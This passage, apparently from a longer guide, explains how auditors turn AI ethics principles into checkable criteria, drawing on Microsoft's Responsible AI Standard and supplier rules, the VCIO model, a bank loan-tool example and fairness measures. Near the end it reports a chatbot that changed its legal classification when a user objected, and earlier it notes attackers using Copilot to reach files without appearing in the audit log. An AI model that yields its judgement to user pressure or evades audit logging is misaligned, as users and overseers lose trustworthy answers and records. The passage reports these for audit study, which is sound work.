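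The team can then look for justifiable factors. Microsoft's examples are background noise in speech recognition and image resolution in facial recognition. The telephone team might write that older callers more often use landlines with poor sound. An auditor can test that explanation by comparing older and younger callers on the same kind of line. If the gap is still 3.5 points, landlines don't explain it. Even if landlines do explain the gap, older callers still get worse service, and the team could have collected more landline recordings.

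Finally, the team tells its customers about the shortfall. This is useful to the retailer, which could let callers choose to speak to a person instead, but the callers may never see the document. So a product could miss both of its pass marks and still go on sale in line with F1, as long as the team reconsidered the design, documented what it found and published the remaining gaps. An auditor should then record both that the team followed the process and that the product did not meet the team's own limits. A report that gives only the first finding would mislead anyone who reads "complies with F1" as "works equally well for older people".

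### When a product misses its pass marks

Microsoft calls its pass marks "Responsible Release Criteria". The consequences of missing them vary from goal to goal, even though the name suggests that a product cannot be released until it meets them.

If a team misses a pass mark for human oversight (goal A5), it must agree with the reviewers named in its impact assessment on how to manage the gap until it can close it. The same applies to goal T1, which covers whether people can make sense of a system that informs decisions. If the system falls into one of Microsoft's "Sensitive Use" categories, such as a possible effect on someone's legal position, the team must also consult the Office of Responsible AI, which oversees the standard. For reliability (RS1), the team has to reassess what the product is for. If the telephone service can't cope with noisy rooms, for example, the team could list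 them as an unsupported use. For fitness for purpose (A3), the team's options are to withdraw the intended use and warn customers, act to close the gap, or discontinue the system.

Goal F3, which covers output that stereotypes, demeans or leaves out groups of people, has no pass marks. Teams must plan and carry out an evaluation, reconsider the design and tell customers about the risks, but they need not decide in advance how much stereotyping is too much. Microsoft acknowledges that methods for reducing these harms are less advanced than those for reducing differences in quality of service. That is an honest reason, but auditors still have no limit to check against for one of the harms that people worry about most with language models. The vagueness objection is therefore stronger against F3 than against F1.

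The firmest controls come earlier and concern a system's purpose more than its performance. Before development starts, a team needs its reviewers to approve the impact assessment. The team must also check whether the system is a Restricted Use, which has special rules, or a Sensitive Use, which the team must report to the Office of Responsible AI. Once a product is built and scheduled for launch, the standard relies more on plans and disclosure.

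The Responsible AI Standard gives almost no detail on two of the six principles. Privacy and security has two goals, each a single sentence requiring compliance with Microsoft's Privacy Standard or its Security Policy. Inclusiveness has one goal, which refers to the company's Accessibility Standards. It makes sense for Microsoft not to write the same rules twice, and its privacy and security teams have their own procedures. But an outside auditor with only the Responsible AI Standard cannot derive any criteria for these principles, and would need the other documents before agreeing to audit a product against all six.

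### The re-engineered standard

Microsoft has since replaced this structure but kept the same principles. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rework the standard, partly because one product may now combine several models with outside tools and data.

The new standard has one chapter for developers and another for deployers. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, and divides it into models, platform services on which customers build their own products, and finished applications. Each category has core requirements that always apply. Scenario requirements apply only in certain cases, such as the most capable models, agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software) and emotionally sensitive conversations. The rules for sensitive conversations, for example, require a team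 to use techniques to prevent a chatbot from behaving as if it were human, and to set boundaries that help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it.

The retailer's chatbot would count as an application. If it only answered questions, it might need to meet little beyond the core requirements, but if it could also issue refunds by itself, the requirements for agents would probably apply. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about their product, and software uses the answers to assign the requirements. This step needs the quality checks Microsoft has added, because one wrong answer could remove a whole group of requirements. An auditor can check the result by examining the product, answering the same questions, and comparing the requirements those answers produce with the ones originally assigned.

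The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, for its own staff or on its websites and products. The team must find out what the developer intended the application for, assess the risks of the planned use, and record the remaining risk and the reasons for going ahead. A deployment in a restricted category cannot proceed. The chapter is a useful model for the retailer, which is also deploying another company's product. The retailer's managers could write a page on why they accept the remaining risk of wrong answers, and an auditor could later compare that page with the complaints.

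Microsoft describes this structure in the report but does not list the numbered requirements, as it did in 2022. For example, it says that there are core requirements for applications, but not whether a team must still set a maximum difference between groups. Microsoft also plans to update the requirements regularly. An outside auditor can still borrow from the 2022 text, but anyone auditing a current Microsoft product against the company's own standard should ask Microsoft for the requirements in force when the product was released.

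### Counting reviews

Microsoft reviews some products centrally before release. From July 2025 to June 2026, it handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative-AI products and features, or about ten every working day. It also handled more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses, nearly a quarter of all those it has received since 2019.

A use counts as sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar systems. Nearly 30% involved custom products, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

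These figures show that teams use the review process a great deal, but not how strict it is, because Microsoft's account of the reviews doesn't include how many products were refused, delayed or sent back for changes. A count of refusals could also mislead, since a team may drop a weak product before the review or fix it during the review. It would be more useful to know how many products missed a pass mark at the first test, how many met it after changes, and how many went on sale without meeting it.

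Microsoft publishes some figures on problems reported by outsiders. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. It classified 13% of cases as harm derived from AI and 28% as not a vulnerability. Someone judging the standard's effect would also want comparable figures for faults Microsoft's own reviewers found before release.

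The case studies in the report are more informative about methods than about results. For MAI-Image-2, a text-to-image model, reviewers checked more than 2,000 images by hand. Microsoft reports that a "very small number" were potentially harmful and rates the risk as low. It doesn't give the number or the limit the team had set beforehand, so a reader can't tell whether 5 harmful images or 50 would have been acceptable. The team working on the earlier MAI-Image-1 made its filters more sensitive to reduce the risk of images showing children in worrying situations, knowing that the filters would also block some harmless pictures. An auditor wants to find such trade-offs in the record, ideally with the rates of harmful images missed and harmless images blocked.

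The team behind Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions about the company's products, runs automated tests of whether its answers are safe and supported by source material. The team halts deployment if the results fall below its quality bars. Microsoft does not publish the bars, but an auditor with access could easily check whether the team followed this rule by looking for a release that went ahead after a failed test.

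The report also describes a logging fault in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. External researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to reach files without the access appearing in the audit log that customers use. Microsoft had recorded the activity elsewhere. It searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and then fixed the fault. Until then, a customer's auditor could have checked the standard log and missed the access, so it is worth comparing a log with a second record before trusting it.

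### The requirements for suppliers

Microsoft also buys AI from other companies, and sets criteria for them in its Supplier Data Protection Requirements. Most of the document is about privacy and security, but Version 10, issued in October 2024, added Section K, which has 18 items on AI systems (Microsoft, 2024). One column lists the requirements and another is headed "Evidence of Compliance", so the supplier and assessor both know in advance what the supplier should produce.

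Several items come from the 2022 standard, some almost word for word.

| Item in version 10 | Source in the 2022 standard | What the supplier must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | RS2.3 | Have a plan for responding to failures, and notify Microsoft of them | A plan with the time needed to restore an earlier version, switch off a feature or update a model |
| 65 | RS1.3 to RS1.5, T2.2 | Disclose error types and measures of performance for each intended use | Acceptable error ranges, known limitations and evidence of accuracy |
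| 67 | RS3.2 | Write a procedure for monitoring the system and reproducing failures | The written procedure |
| 68 | RS3.1 | List the monitoring methods, including ways for customers and the public to report problems | The written list |
| 69 | A3.7, RS3.7 | Withdraw the use, fix the fault or discontinue the system if it proves unfit for an intended use | A written procedure for doing so |
| 70 | F1.1, F1.7 | Disclose which groups may get worse service and what accounts for it | Documents, if Microsoft asks for them |

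Item 56 works well as an audit criterion because two assessors who read the same plan should agree on whether it gives a time for switching off a feature. But that time is only the supplier's estimate, so a careful assessor would ask the supplier to switch off a feature in a test environment and would time how long it takes.

Item 65 comes closest to an outcome criterion because it requires the supplier to produce evidence of its system's accuracy. But as in Microsoft's own standard, the party being audited decides what error range is acceptable.

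Item 69 requires action but lists a procedure as evidence. A supplier that has written instructions for withdrawing an unsafe use, and has ignored them, could still hand over that document. The assessor should choose a real fault from the supplier's log and trace what happened next.

Of the supplier requirements, item 70 omits the most from Microsoft's own standard. It keeps F1.1, on identifying groups, and F1.7, on justifiable factors, but leaves out the steps between them: setting minimum performance levels for the groups, testing against those levels and reconsidering the design. It mentions a failure to meet "any target minimum performance level" but never requires the supplier to set one. A supplier could name older callers as a group at risk and attribute the problem to background noise without measuring anything.

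### Evidence that doesn't match its requirement

Item 63 has a different fault, which is that its evidence doesn't match its requirement. It requires AI systems to be transparent and explainable, and suppliers to provide insight into how the systems make decisions. But the evidence is a log of system failures, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and reported misuse, with the steps taken to resolve them.

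Such a log has little to do with explaining a decision. A supplier that keeps an excellent log of crashes and complaints has the evidence that item 63 lists, even if nobody can say why its software ranked one job applicant above another. A supplier whose software gives clear reasons for every ranking lacks that evidence if its log is poor. Item 64, on monitoring, has exactly the same text in its evidence column, where it makes sense. The most likely explanation is that somebody copied the text into the wrong row.

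Microsoft's own standard has a better test in Goal T1, which requires a team to work out how it will evaluate whether people can interpret the system's output reasonably well, set pass marks and carry out the evaluation. For the ranking software, an assessor could ask for the results of a trial in which recruiters read the explanations and then said what had lowered an applicant's score. An auditor can easily find errors like the one in item 63 by reading the evidence column first and trying to guess the requirement from it.

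### Sanctions and outside assessment

Microsoft enforces these requirements through its purchasing system. It gives each supplier a green or red status under the *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), which accompanies version 12. Suppliers have 90 days each year to confirm that they comply. If a supplier misses the deadline, its status turns red, and Microsoft's staff cannot process new purchase orders that fall under the programme until it is green again. A supplier that leaves tasks unfinished after changing its profile also risks being cut off from the payment system. Microsoft already had red status and the 90-day limit in version 11.

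This programme shows that a customer can enforce a standard without a law, as long as suppliers need its business. Critics who call AI ethics unenforceable are often thinking of voluntary pledges instead. The retailer has far less buying power than Microsoft, but it could still withhold payment until its supplier delivers the test results. The programme's weakness is that suppliers mostly get red status for unfinished paperwork, so a supplier whose product works badly can stay green if it submits everything on time.

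Under version 12, every supplier that develops, installs or runs AI systems needs independent assurance as well as its own declaration. It can hire an assessor to check it against Section K, or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Microsoft treats as a close match. For online software services, the guide requires a security certificate to cover the service itself and tells suppliers not to send one for a data centre. It has no similar warning for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a buyer copying this scheme should add one.

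The supplier chooses the assessor and pays for the work. Assessors must have enough technical training and subject knowledge, and a professional affiliation or qualification. Membership of an accountancy body or a privacy or security certification meets the second requirement. The guide does not explicitly require experience of testing AI, so a great deal depends on how seriously assessors take the general requirement for technical knowledge.

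The assessor then writes a letter to Microsoft. It must be "unqualified", meaning that it contains no exceptions, and the supplier has to correct every failure before submitting it. This puts pressure on suppliers to fix problems, but the letter doesn't show what the assessor found at first. A supplier that passed straight away would submit much the same letter as one that failed ten requirements and spent two months correcting them. A customer that wants to know which suppliers are improving should ask for the original findings as well as the final result.

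### What version 12 removed

Version 12 took effect at the end of March 2026. In *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), Kathryn Young of the assessment firm Schellman reports that the whole document now has 63 requirements, down from 67 in version 11. Much of the reduction comes from merging overlapping items, but Young also reports that Microsoft removed the requirements for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and for disclosing demographic groups at risk of worse service. Schellman sells these assessments, so it has a reason to follow the wording closely and perhaps to make the changes sound important.

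Microsoft's own text confirms both removals. In the Spanish edition of version 12, Section K has 13 items, and none requires red teaming or the disclosure of groups at risk (Microsoft, 2026). The front of the document still defines red teaming, although no item in Section K uses the term. The item on incident response still mentions "Sensitive Use", but the document no longer defines it.

Suppliers must still consider bias in their risk assessments, but the evidence for those assessments no longer mentions unequal effects on demographic groups. Suppliers must also still document their defences against known attacks, such as prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but in practice they now don't have to show that anyone has tried to break those defences. The mismatch over explainability remains, as item 58, about a year and a half after version 10.

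Microsoft may deal with these risks in other ways. Individual contracts and departments can add requirements, and the new Deployer Chapter requires Microsoft's own staff to assess the applications it buys. Its internal red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before. Still, a supplier's assessor checks what is in Section K. Other buyers who copied version 10 into their contracts have good reason to keep the two deleted items, and to add the pass marks and tests that the item on demographic groups never had.

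One of the additions, item 52, is hard to audit. It bars a supplier, in its work for Microsoft, from developing, selling or using any AI system that counts as a "prohibited practice". The wording resembles the bans in the EU AI Act, but the item neither cites the Act nor defines the term. It requires the supplier to provide documents as evidence on request, but does not specify which ones. An assessor could make the item workable by asking the supplier to explain, for each of its systems, why none of the practices banned by the Act applies.

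Young also reads the new guide as letting Microsoft change a supplier's status to red for failing to produce evidence of compliance on request. The guide mentions that sanction in its section on data incidents, so it is less clear that it applies to a routine request, such as one for accuracy figures. A buyer who wants that power should state it plainly in the contract.

### What Google and IBM publish

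Google and IBM have published other kinds of useful material. Google issued its AI Principles in 2018 and replaced them in February 2025 with a shorter set that dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. It also publishes model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose, test results and limitations. A model card gives an auditor some initial evidence about the model, but not about the finished product.

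IBM bases its approach on explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. In 2018 it released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. The telephone team could use such a toolkit to compare results for different groups of callers, though, as with AI Verify, it would have to set the acceptable gap itself. Microsoft's 2022 standard is a better starting point for writing requirements than either company's principles, because it sets out the steps from naming a group to publishing the results. Whoever writes the requirements must then supply the numbers and decide whether a product that doesn't meet them may go on sale.

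## Writing audit criteria from a principle

An auditor can turn a principle into criteria in six steps: specifying the product, its uses and the people it affects; deciding what the principle means for those people; choosing what to observe; setting a pass mark; naming the evidence; and defining failure. The order matters because an auditor who starts with existing data tends to check whatever the company already measures.

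Suppose a bank buys a tool that reads personal loan applications and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer sees the recommendation and makes the decision. The bank has adopted the principle of human oversight, which says that people should supervise an AI system and be able to correct it. The bank wants an auditor to check the tool against that principle.

### The product and the people it affects

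The auditor first writes a description of the product that covers the version of the tool, the screen that officers see, their instructions, and how many applications each officer handles in a day. Workload belongs in the description because an officer can read 20 files in a day but not 200.

The description should also include the system's intended uses. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. So the auditor should read the adverts as well as the manual. If the manual requires officers to review every file but the supplier's website advertises a decision in ten seconds, the bank has to settle which one describes the system it bought.

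The tool most obviously affects applicants, and some are more exposed than others. A recent immigrant with a steady salary but no local credit history may well get a worse recommendation than someone whose file looks like thousands of earlier ones. The tool also affects the officers, since the bank may blame them for decisions they had no time to check.

### What the principle means for them

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), a specification from the German engineering association VDE, distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. With a "human in command", a person makes the final decision based on the system's suggestions. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision cycle. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene during design and then monitor the system in operation. The bank has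 put a human in command, but that doesn't determine what the officer must be able to do.

One way to derive audit criteria from a principle is to list how the product could breach it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a framework for internal audits, recommends building the risk analysis around such failures. At the bank, an officer might accept every recommendation without opening the file, spot a mistake but lack permission to change it, or overrule good recommendations out of habit or prejudice. The bank can turn these failures into a requirement that officers correct wrong recommendations before the applicant hears the decision and leave right ones alone.

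The auditor should also ask some applicants the same question, since they may want something the bank hasn't considered, such as ten minutes with a person who will listen to why they missed two payments. If the bank decides to leave that out, the auditor should note the omission in the report.

### Something to observe

The bank already logs how often officers overrule the tool, but auditors can use that rate as an indicator only if they also know how many recommendations were wrong. A rate of 1% could mean that the tool is nearly always right or that officers have stopped checking its recommendations.

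To find out, two senior underwriters can decide a random sample of 1,000 real applications without seeing the tool's recommendations. If the tool is wrong 4% of the time, the sample will contain about 960 right recommendations, enough to estimate how often officers overturn them, but only about 40 wrong ones, too few for a firm estimate of how many mistakes officers catch. The auditor can add 100 fictional applications with wrong recommendations to the officers' ordinary queue, spread over three months, because an officer who sees a mistake in every third file will start looking for them. The bank should tell its staff that such tests happen, but not when.

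"Wrong" here means contrary to the bank's lending policy, given the facts in the file. If the policy itself is unfair, officers could get a perfect score by applying it faithfully, so the policy needs its own criterion.

### The pass mark

Suppose the bank proposes that officers should correct at least 90% of wrong recommendations and overturn no more than 5% of right ones. Officers could meet both limits and still add more errors than they remove. In a year with 10,000 applications, the tool makes 400 wrong recommendations and 9,600 right ones. Officers who only just meet the limits would correct 360 mistakes and introduce 480. Applicants would get 520 wrong decisions, compared with 400 if nobody had checked the tool.

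Officers who correct 360 mistakes do more good than harm only if they overturn fewer than 360 (3.75%) of the 9,600 right recommendations. With a limit of 1%, officers who only just pass would leave 40 mistakes uncorrected and introduce 96, or 136 wrong decisions in total. This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. Someone who thinks that refusing a good applicant does more harm than approving a bad one could ask for separate limits for the two kinds of mistake.

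The record should state who set each pass mark, when, and why. Microsoft's teams set their own, and a bank that does the same can choose a limit it already meets. It would be better for the auditor to propose the figures, and for the bank's risk committee and a representative of applicants, such as a debt-advice charity, to comment on them before the test. Critics can challenge a reason that refers to consequences, such as 136 wrong decisions instead of 400, more easily than one that only cites "industry practice".

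### Evidence and failure

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a checkable claim about robustness must specify the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions, and the criterion for accepting the result. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, though nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. Claims about the loan tool must specify conditions too, because a test in a quiet week in August is poor evidence of what officers do on the last day of the quarter with 60 files waiting.

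| Audit criterion | Evidence | Not met if |
|---|---|---|
| Every officer can change a recommendation without a manager's approval | Permission settings, and a trial by one officer in each role | Any officer cannot |
| Officers correct at least 90% of wrong recommendations | Decisions on 100 fictional applications over three months, including the end of a quarter, with the tool's version | They correct fewer than 90 |
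| Officers overturn no more than 1% of right recommendations | Decisions on the right recommendations among 1,000 real applications from the same months, with the underwriters' own decisions | They overturn more than 1% |

The parties should also agree beforehand on how to treat missing evidence. If the bank loses one of the three months of logs, the auditor could record the criterion as not met or as undetermined, but shouldn't have to negotiate that choice after seeing the other two months.

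### The VCIO model

The VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables) model is a formal version of this procedure. A 2020 report from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung introduced it, along with a proposal for AI ratings modelled on the energy labels on fridges. VDE published a revised version in 2022 as VDE SPEC 90012, with contributors from companies such as Siemens, SAP and BASF.

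| Level | Purpose | Example from VDE SPEC 90012 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Names a general concern | Accountability |
| Criterion | Defines what fulfils or violates the value | Responsible human oversight |
| Indicator | Gives a question to answer about the system | Has anyone defined the expertise a user needs to judge the results? |
| Observable | Gives a graded answer, from A (best) to G (worst) | A: documented and appropriate for the purpose. G: no measures taken |

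A "criterion" in this model is broader than an audit criterion, because nobody can check it until it has indicators and observables. Hauschke and Hildebrandt stress that the lower levels do not follow logically from the higher ones, so people have to make new value judgements at each level and negotiate the details.

The assessor converts the grades to scores, from 0 for A to 6 for G, and averages the scores of a criterion's indicators. The assessor then rounds the average to a whole number and converts it back into a grade. Two kinds of indicator can override the average. A negative anchor is a necessary condition, so a G on it gives the criterion a G. The loan tool's first audit criterion is similar, since officers' skills don't help if they cannot change a decision. A positive anchor is a sufficient condition, so an A on it gives the criterion an A.

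The assessor then averages the criteria to get a grade for the value, and there are no anchors at this level. Accountability has three criteria: processes over the life cycle, corporate liability, and human oversight. A product that scores A, A and G averages 2, which is a C. A bank that looked only at that C would not know that the product had the worst possible grade for human oversight, so buyers should read the grades for each criterion. The specification sets no minimum grade and leaves that decision to companies, users and governments.

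In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) add a level for principles between values and criteria, because they see a value as a description of something good and a principle as guidance on how to act. They applied their version to a robot that scouts for radiological hazards and to a face-swapping system, and argue that the indicators have to be adapted to each context. If they are right, a B rating doesn't mean quite the same thing for both systems, which limits the use of a single label for all AI.

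### When the indicator measures something else

A measurement has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. An indicator without construct validity can produce precise, repeatable findings about the wrong concept.

VDE SPEC 90012 has this problem with the loan tool. Because the officer makes the final decision, the assessor can skip three of the specification's five indicators for human oversight. The other two cover whether the documentation defines the expertise users need and how much effort users need to understand and operate the system. The tool could get an A on both even if officers accept every recommendation unread, and software that takes no effort to use may encourage that. A third indicator covers whether a system interferes with an operator's decisions, but it applies only to systems with a human in the loop, and its top grade depends on documentation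 and interface design. A fourth, on how quickly a person can take over, comes closer to measuring behaviour, because its top grade requires tests of the handover under all operating conditions.

Compliance-checking software can have a similar fault. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such tools. Some give a compliance score that may come from the user's own answers or from matching documents to a checklist, without any quantitative test of the AI system. Each of the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, is covered by only four or five of the 12 tools. Microsoft's item 63 also measures the wrong thing, because it lists a log of failures as evidence of explainability.

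An auditor can look for this fault by trying to imagine a product that scores well but violates the principle, and one that respects the principle but scores badly. If either is easy to imagine, the indicator needs work. The criteria for the loan tool partly fail this check. Any attentive officer will notice an income with an extra zero. But if the tool slightly underrates every self-employed applicant, each file will look reasonable by itself, and officers could catch 95 of the 100 planted errors without noticing the pattern. The auditor should therefore copy the planted errors from mistakes the tool has made, and separately check how it treats groups of similar applicants. Comparing the results with applicants' appeals would also help. If the teams that catch the most planted errors also lose the fewest appeals, there is more reason to trust the test.

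### When two principles conflict

To find out whether the tool refuses more applicants from one ethnic group than another, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but privacy is a reason not to collect it. Leaving ethnicity out of the data doesn't make the tool fair, because a postcode can act as a proxy that carries much of the same information.

VDE SPEC 90012 contains this conflict between protecting personal data and checking for bias. A developer who can justify that a dataset contains no personal data gets an A for the whole criterion on protecting personal data, because that indicator is a positive anchor. On another indicator, developers get the best grade if they analyse their data for potential bias and proxies, which is hard to do without information about the people concerned.

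Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, discusses how decision-makers should respond when accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency conflict. No formula settles this for every product, but redesigning the test can often reduce the conflict. The bank could invite a sample of applicants to state their ethnicity voluntarily, give the answers to a team that has no part in lending, publish only group totals and delete the answers after the audit. It would need legal advice first, and the test would be weaker because people who volunteer may differ from people who don't.

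Someone has to decide how to resolve any remaining conflict, and the auditor should record which principle was relaxed, by how much, and who agreed to it. Each principle can then still have its own criterion. The privacy criterion might allow only three named testers to open the answers and require them to delete the answers within 30 days. The fairness criterion might set a maximum difference between groups, though measures of fairness can also conflict with one another.

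Human oversight causes conflicts too. A log of how long each officer spends on each file helps show whether they read it, but it also lets the bank monitor its staff minute by minute. Officers who can overrule the tool may bring in their own prejudices, so a bank that strengthens oversight should check who benefits when officers change a decision.

### Are principles too vague to audit?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts". People can reasonably disagree about what they mean and derive incompatible requirements from them. Widespread agreement on a principle therefore does not justify any particular requirement, and each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification. Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, which also relies on broad principles but has resources for applying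 them that AI developers largely lack. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have centuries of professional norms. The American Medical Association has revised its code of ethics since 1847, and it is now highly detailed. Ethics committees and licensing boards assess difficult cases.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls many principles meaningless because companies can define a term such as "justice" to suit a product they have already designed. Another of his examples is sustainability, which even the oil and gas industry invokes to promote AI. He expects turning principles into technical rules to be "difficult or even impossible".

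Defenders of ethical guidelines agree that a principle alone gives too little guidance, but reply that many guidelines now add detailed requirements. A guideline can also require a company to choose a definition, apply it and publish it, which gives an auditor something to check. Some vagueness is useful, since the right balance between accuracy and explanation may differ between a hospital and a police force. Munn recommends auditing as one alternative to AI ethics, but auditors need criteria too, so they will face the same arguments over what to measure and how much is enough.

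The loan example supports the defenders on one point. The bank and its critics can disagree about the 1% limit and still agree on whether officers exceeded it. Companies do undergo audits based on ethics principles. Mökander spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through one. Laws, like principles, are often abstract, which makes them harder to apply but not useless. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues cite a review of research on making software comply with regulations, in which 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge listed abstractness.

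None of this answers Mittelstadt's main point. Even if everyone at the bank favours human oversight, that doesn't show that 90% is the right figure, or that catching mistakes matters more than giving applicants a conversation. It doesn't answer Munn's worry either, because a bank that wanted an easy audit could define oversight as having an override button. Publishing that definition helps only if someone with influence reads it, and an applicant who needs a loan this week has little influence. An auditor should therefore write that the tool met three criteria, set by named people for stated reasons, rather than only that it "complies with the principle of human oversight".

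Another defence, from law and accounting, is that broad principles resist loopholes better than detailed rules. Suppose a rule makes companies report a lease as a debt once the payments reach 90% of the asset's value. A company can then write its leases at 89%. If the standard instead requires accounts to give a true picture of what the company owes, the auditor has grounds to object. Similarly, a bank could satisfy a rule requiring an override button by hiding the button behind four menus, but it would struggle to show that this satisfied a principle requiring oversight. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, cite accounting research from 2003 and 2014 for the claim that auditing is better under principles than under rules, though they expect a mixture to be both inevitable and wise.

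That evidence may not carry over to AI. Accountants who apply a broad principle can rely on training, licences, precedents and courts, much the same supports that Mittelstadt finds missing in AI. An AI auditor with only a principle has few precedents to cite when a client disagrees. For now, the criteria should decide the findings, and the auditor should be able to add a reasoned note if a product meets them in a way that defeats their purpose. The note wouldn't change "met" to "not met", but readers would know about the problem, and whoever writes the next set of criteria would know what to fix.

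### Whether auditors agree

If a standard is too vague, competent auditors will draw different conclusions from the same evidence. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the closest evidence on this. The study used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, each concerning one article of the EU AI Act, such as Article 14 on human oversight. Three people from a team of six lawyers, law graduates and law students rated how likely each excerpt was to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

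The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.651, which they call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. The widest split concerned risk management in a credit-scoring system, where the ratings were 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one consistently harsh and the other consistently lenient, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. A shared pass mark should reduce differences in strictness, but it won't help if two auditors understand the requirement differently.

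Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues asked five AI ethics experts to judge the risk level of two real systems under the Act. All five rated a tool for ranking job applicants high risk. For software that analyses medical scans, three chose high risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. The experts also checked whether 15 facts that a program had extracted from the systems' documentation were right, and 62 of their 72 answers were yes. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.03 for those answers. If people say yes 86% of the time, two of them will agree about 76% of the time by chance, so alpha stays near zero unless they also say no to the same items. Anyone who reports alpha should therefore give the raw agreement as well.

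Neither study had auditors test a working product against agreed pass marks. In a direct experiment, two teams would separately audit the same loan tool against the same three criteria, while two other teams would audit it using only the principle. Comparing how closely each pair's findings agree would show how much the criteria improve agreement. A bank can run a small version before its audit by having two auditors separately judge the same 20 files and rewriting any criterion on which they differ.

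Language models can match experts' typical ratings. In the study by Marino and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. But where the experts gave 1, 5 and 5, the median of 5 hides their disagreement. *PASTA* (2026), which checks AI products against several laws, made a panel of human experts more consistent when its developers added it as an extra rater. However, a rater who always stays near the middle makes any panel look more consistent. Chatbots can also be inconsistent. Tao and colleagues found that one classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

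### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed audit standards can do harm, partly because they go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT changed underlying models and gained the ability to read images and then to create them, so an audit standard for the first version would have missed much of what the later ones did. New software built around a model can also change the risks. For example, tools such as AutoGPT enabled models that could only write text to carry out multi-step projects.

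Fixed limits also tend to become targets. If reducing bias costs money, a company has a reason to stop just inside the permitted maximum. Published tests can leak into a model's training data, so that the model scores well without being any safer. As organisations issue more standards that are inconsistent with each other, any one of them becomes harder to establish as the norm.

One proposal would create a permanent board to develop audit methods and keep them up to date. It would be modeled partly on the board that sets American accounting standards, which gives guidance as new problems arise, and on the US workplace-safety regulator, which writes letters explaining how its rules apply to new cases. The AI board would issue guidance and leave regulation to governments. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public would take part, including people harmed by AI systems. The board's standards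 would also cover how companies develop their products, because some faults, such as tampering with training data, may not be visible in the finished model.

Such a board could supply some of the precedents that AI auditors lack. For instance, it could decide whether planted errors are a sound test of human oversight. It could also publish worked examples and revise them when banks replace scoring tools with chatbots for applicants.

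The case against fixed standards is convincing, but it doesn't show that a board would do better. Frequent revision can weaken a standard as easily as improve it. Microsoft, for example, updated its supplier requirements twice in about a year and a half and dropped the one on red teaming in the process. Europe's existing standards bodies missed two deadlines for their first AI standards, so a committee with a broad membership may be slow. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. They also want AI companies to help create the board, so its funding and voting rules are important.

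Changing the criteria also makes results harder to compare from year to year. If officers correct 91% of planted errors one year and 96% the next, they may have improved, or the new errors may have been easier to spot. The auditor can reduce this problem by keeping part of the old test for a year after introducing the new one. Publishing the percentage alongside the pass or fail would also help with targets, because a bank whose officers catch 97% of mistakes could show that it does better than one that stopped at 90%.

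## Testing a product for fairness

Auditors can measure fairness in several precise ways. A product can pass on one measure and fail on another, so the finding can depend on which measure they use.

For example, an employer might use an AI tool to choose which job applicants to interview. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which could be men and women or two ethnic groups. In six months, the tool selects 200 of the 400 applicants from group A and 38 of the 100 from group B. Two experienced recruiters also judge every application against the job description, without seeing the tool's choices. They consider 240 people in group A and 48 in group B qualified. The tool selects 180 of the qualified people in group A and 36 of those in group B.

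### The main measures

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | What equal values mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Selected ÷ all applicants | 200 ÷ 400 = 50% | 38 ÷ 100 = 38% | Both groups have the same chance of an interview |
| Impact ratio | Selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 38% ÷ 50% = 0.76 | The same idea, expressed as a ratio |
| True-positive rate | Qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people | 180 ÷ 240 = 75% | 36 ÷ 48 = 75% | Qualified people have the same chance in both groups |
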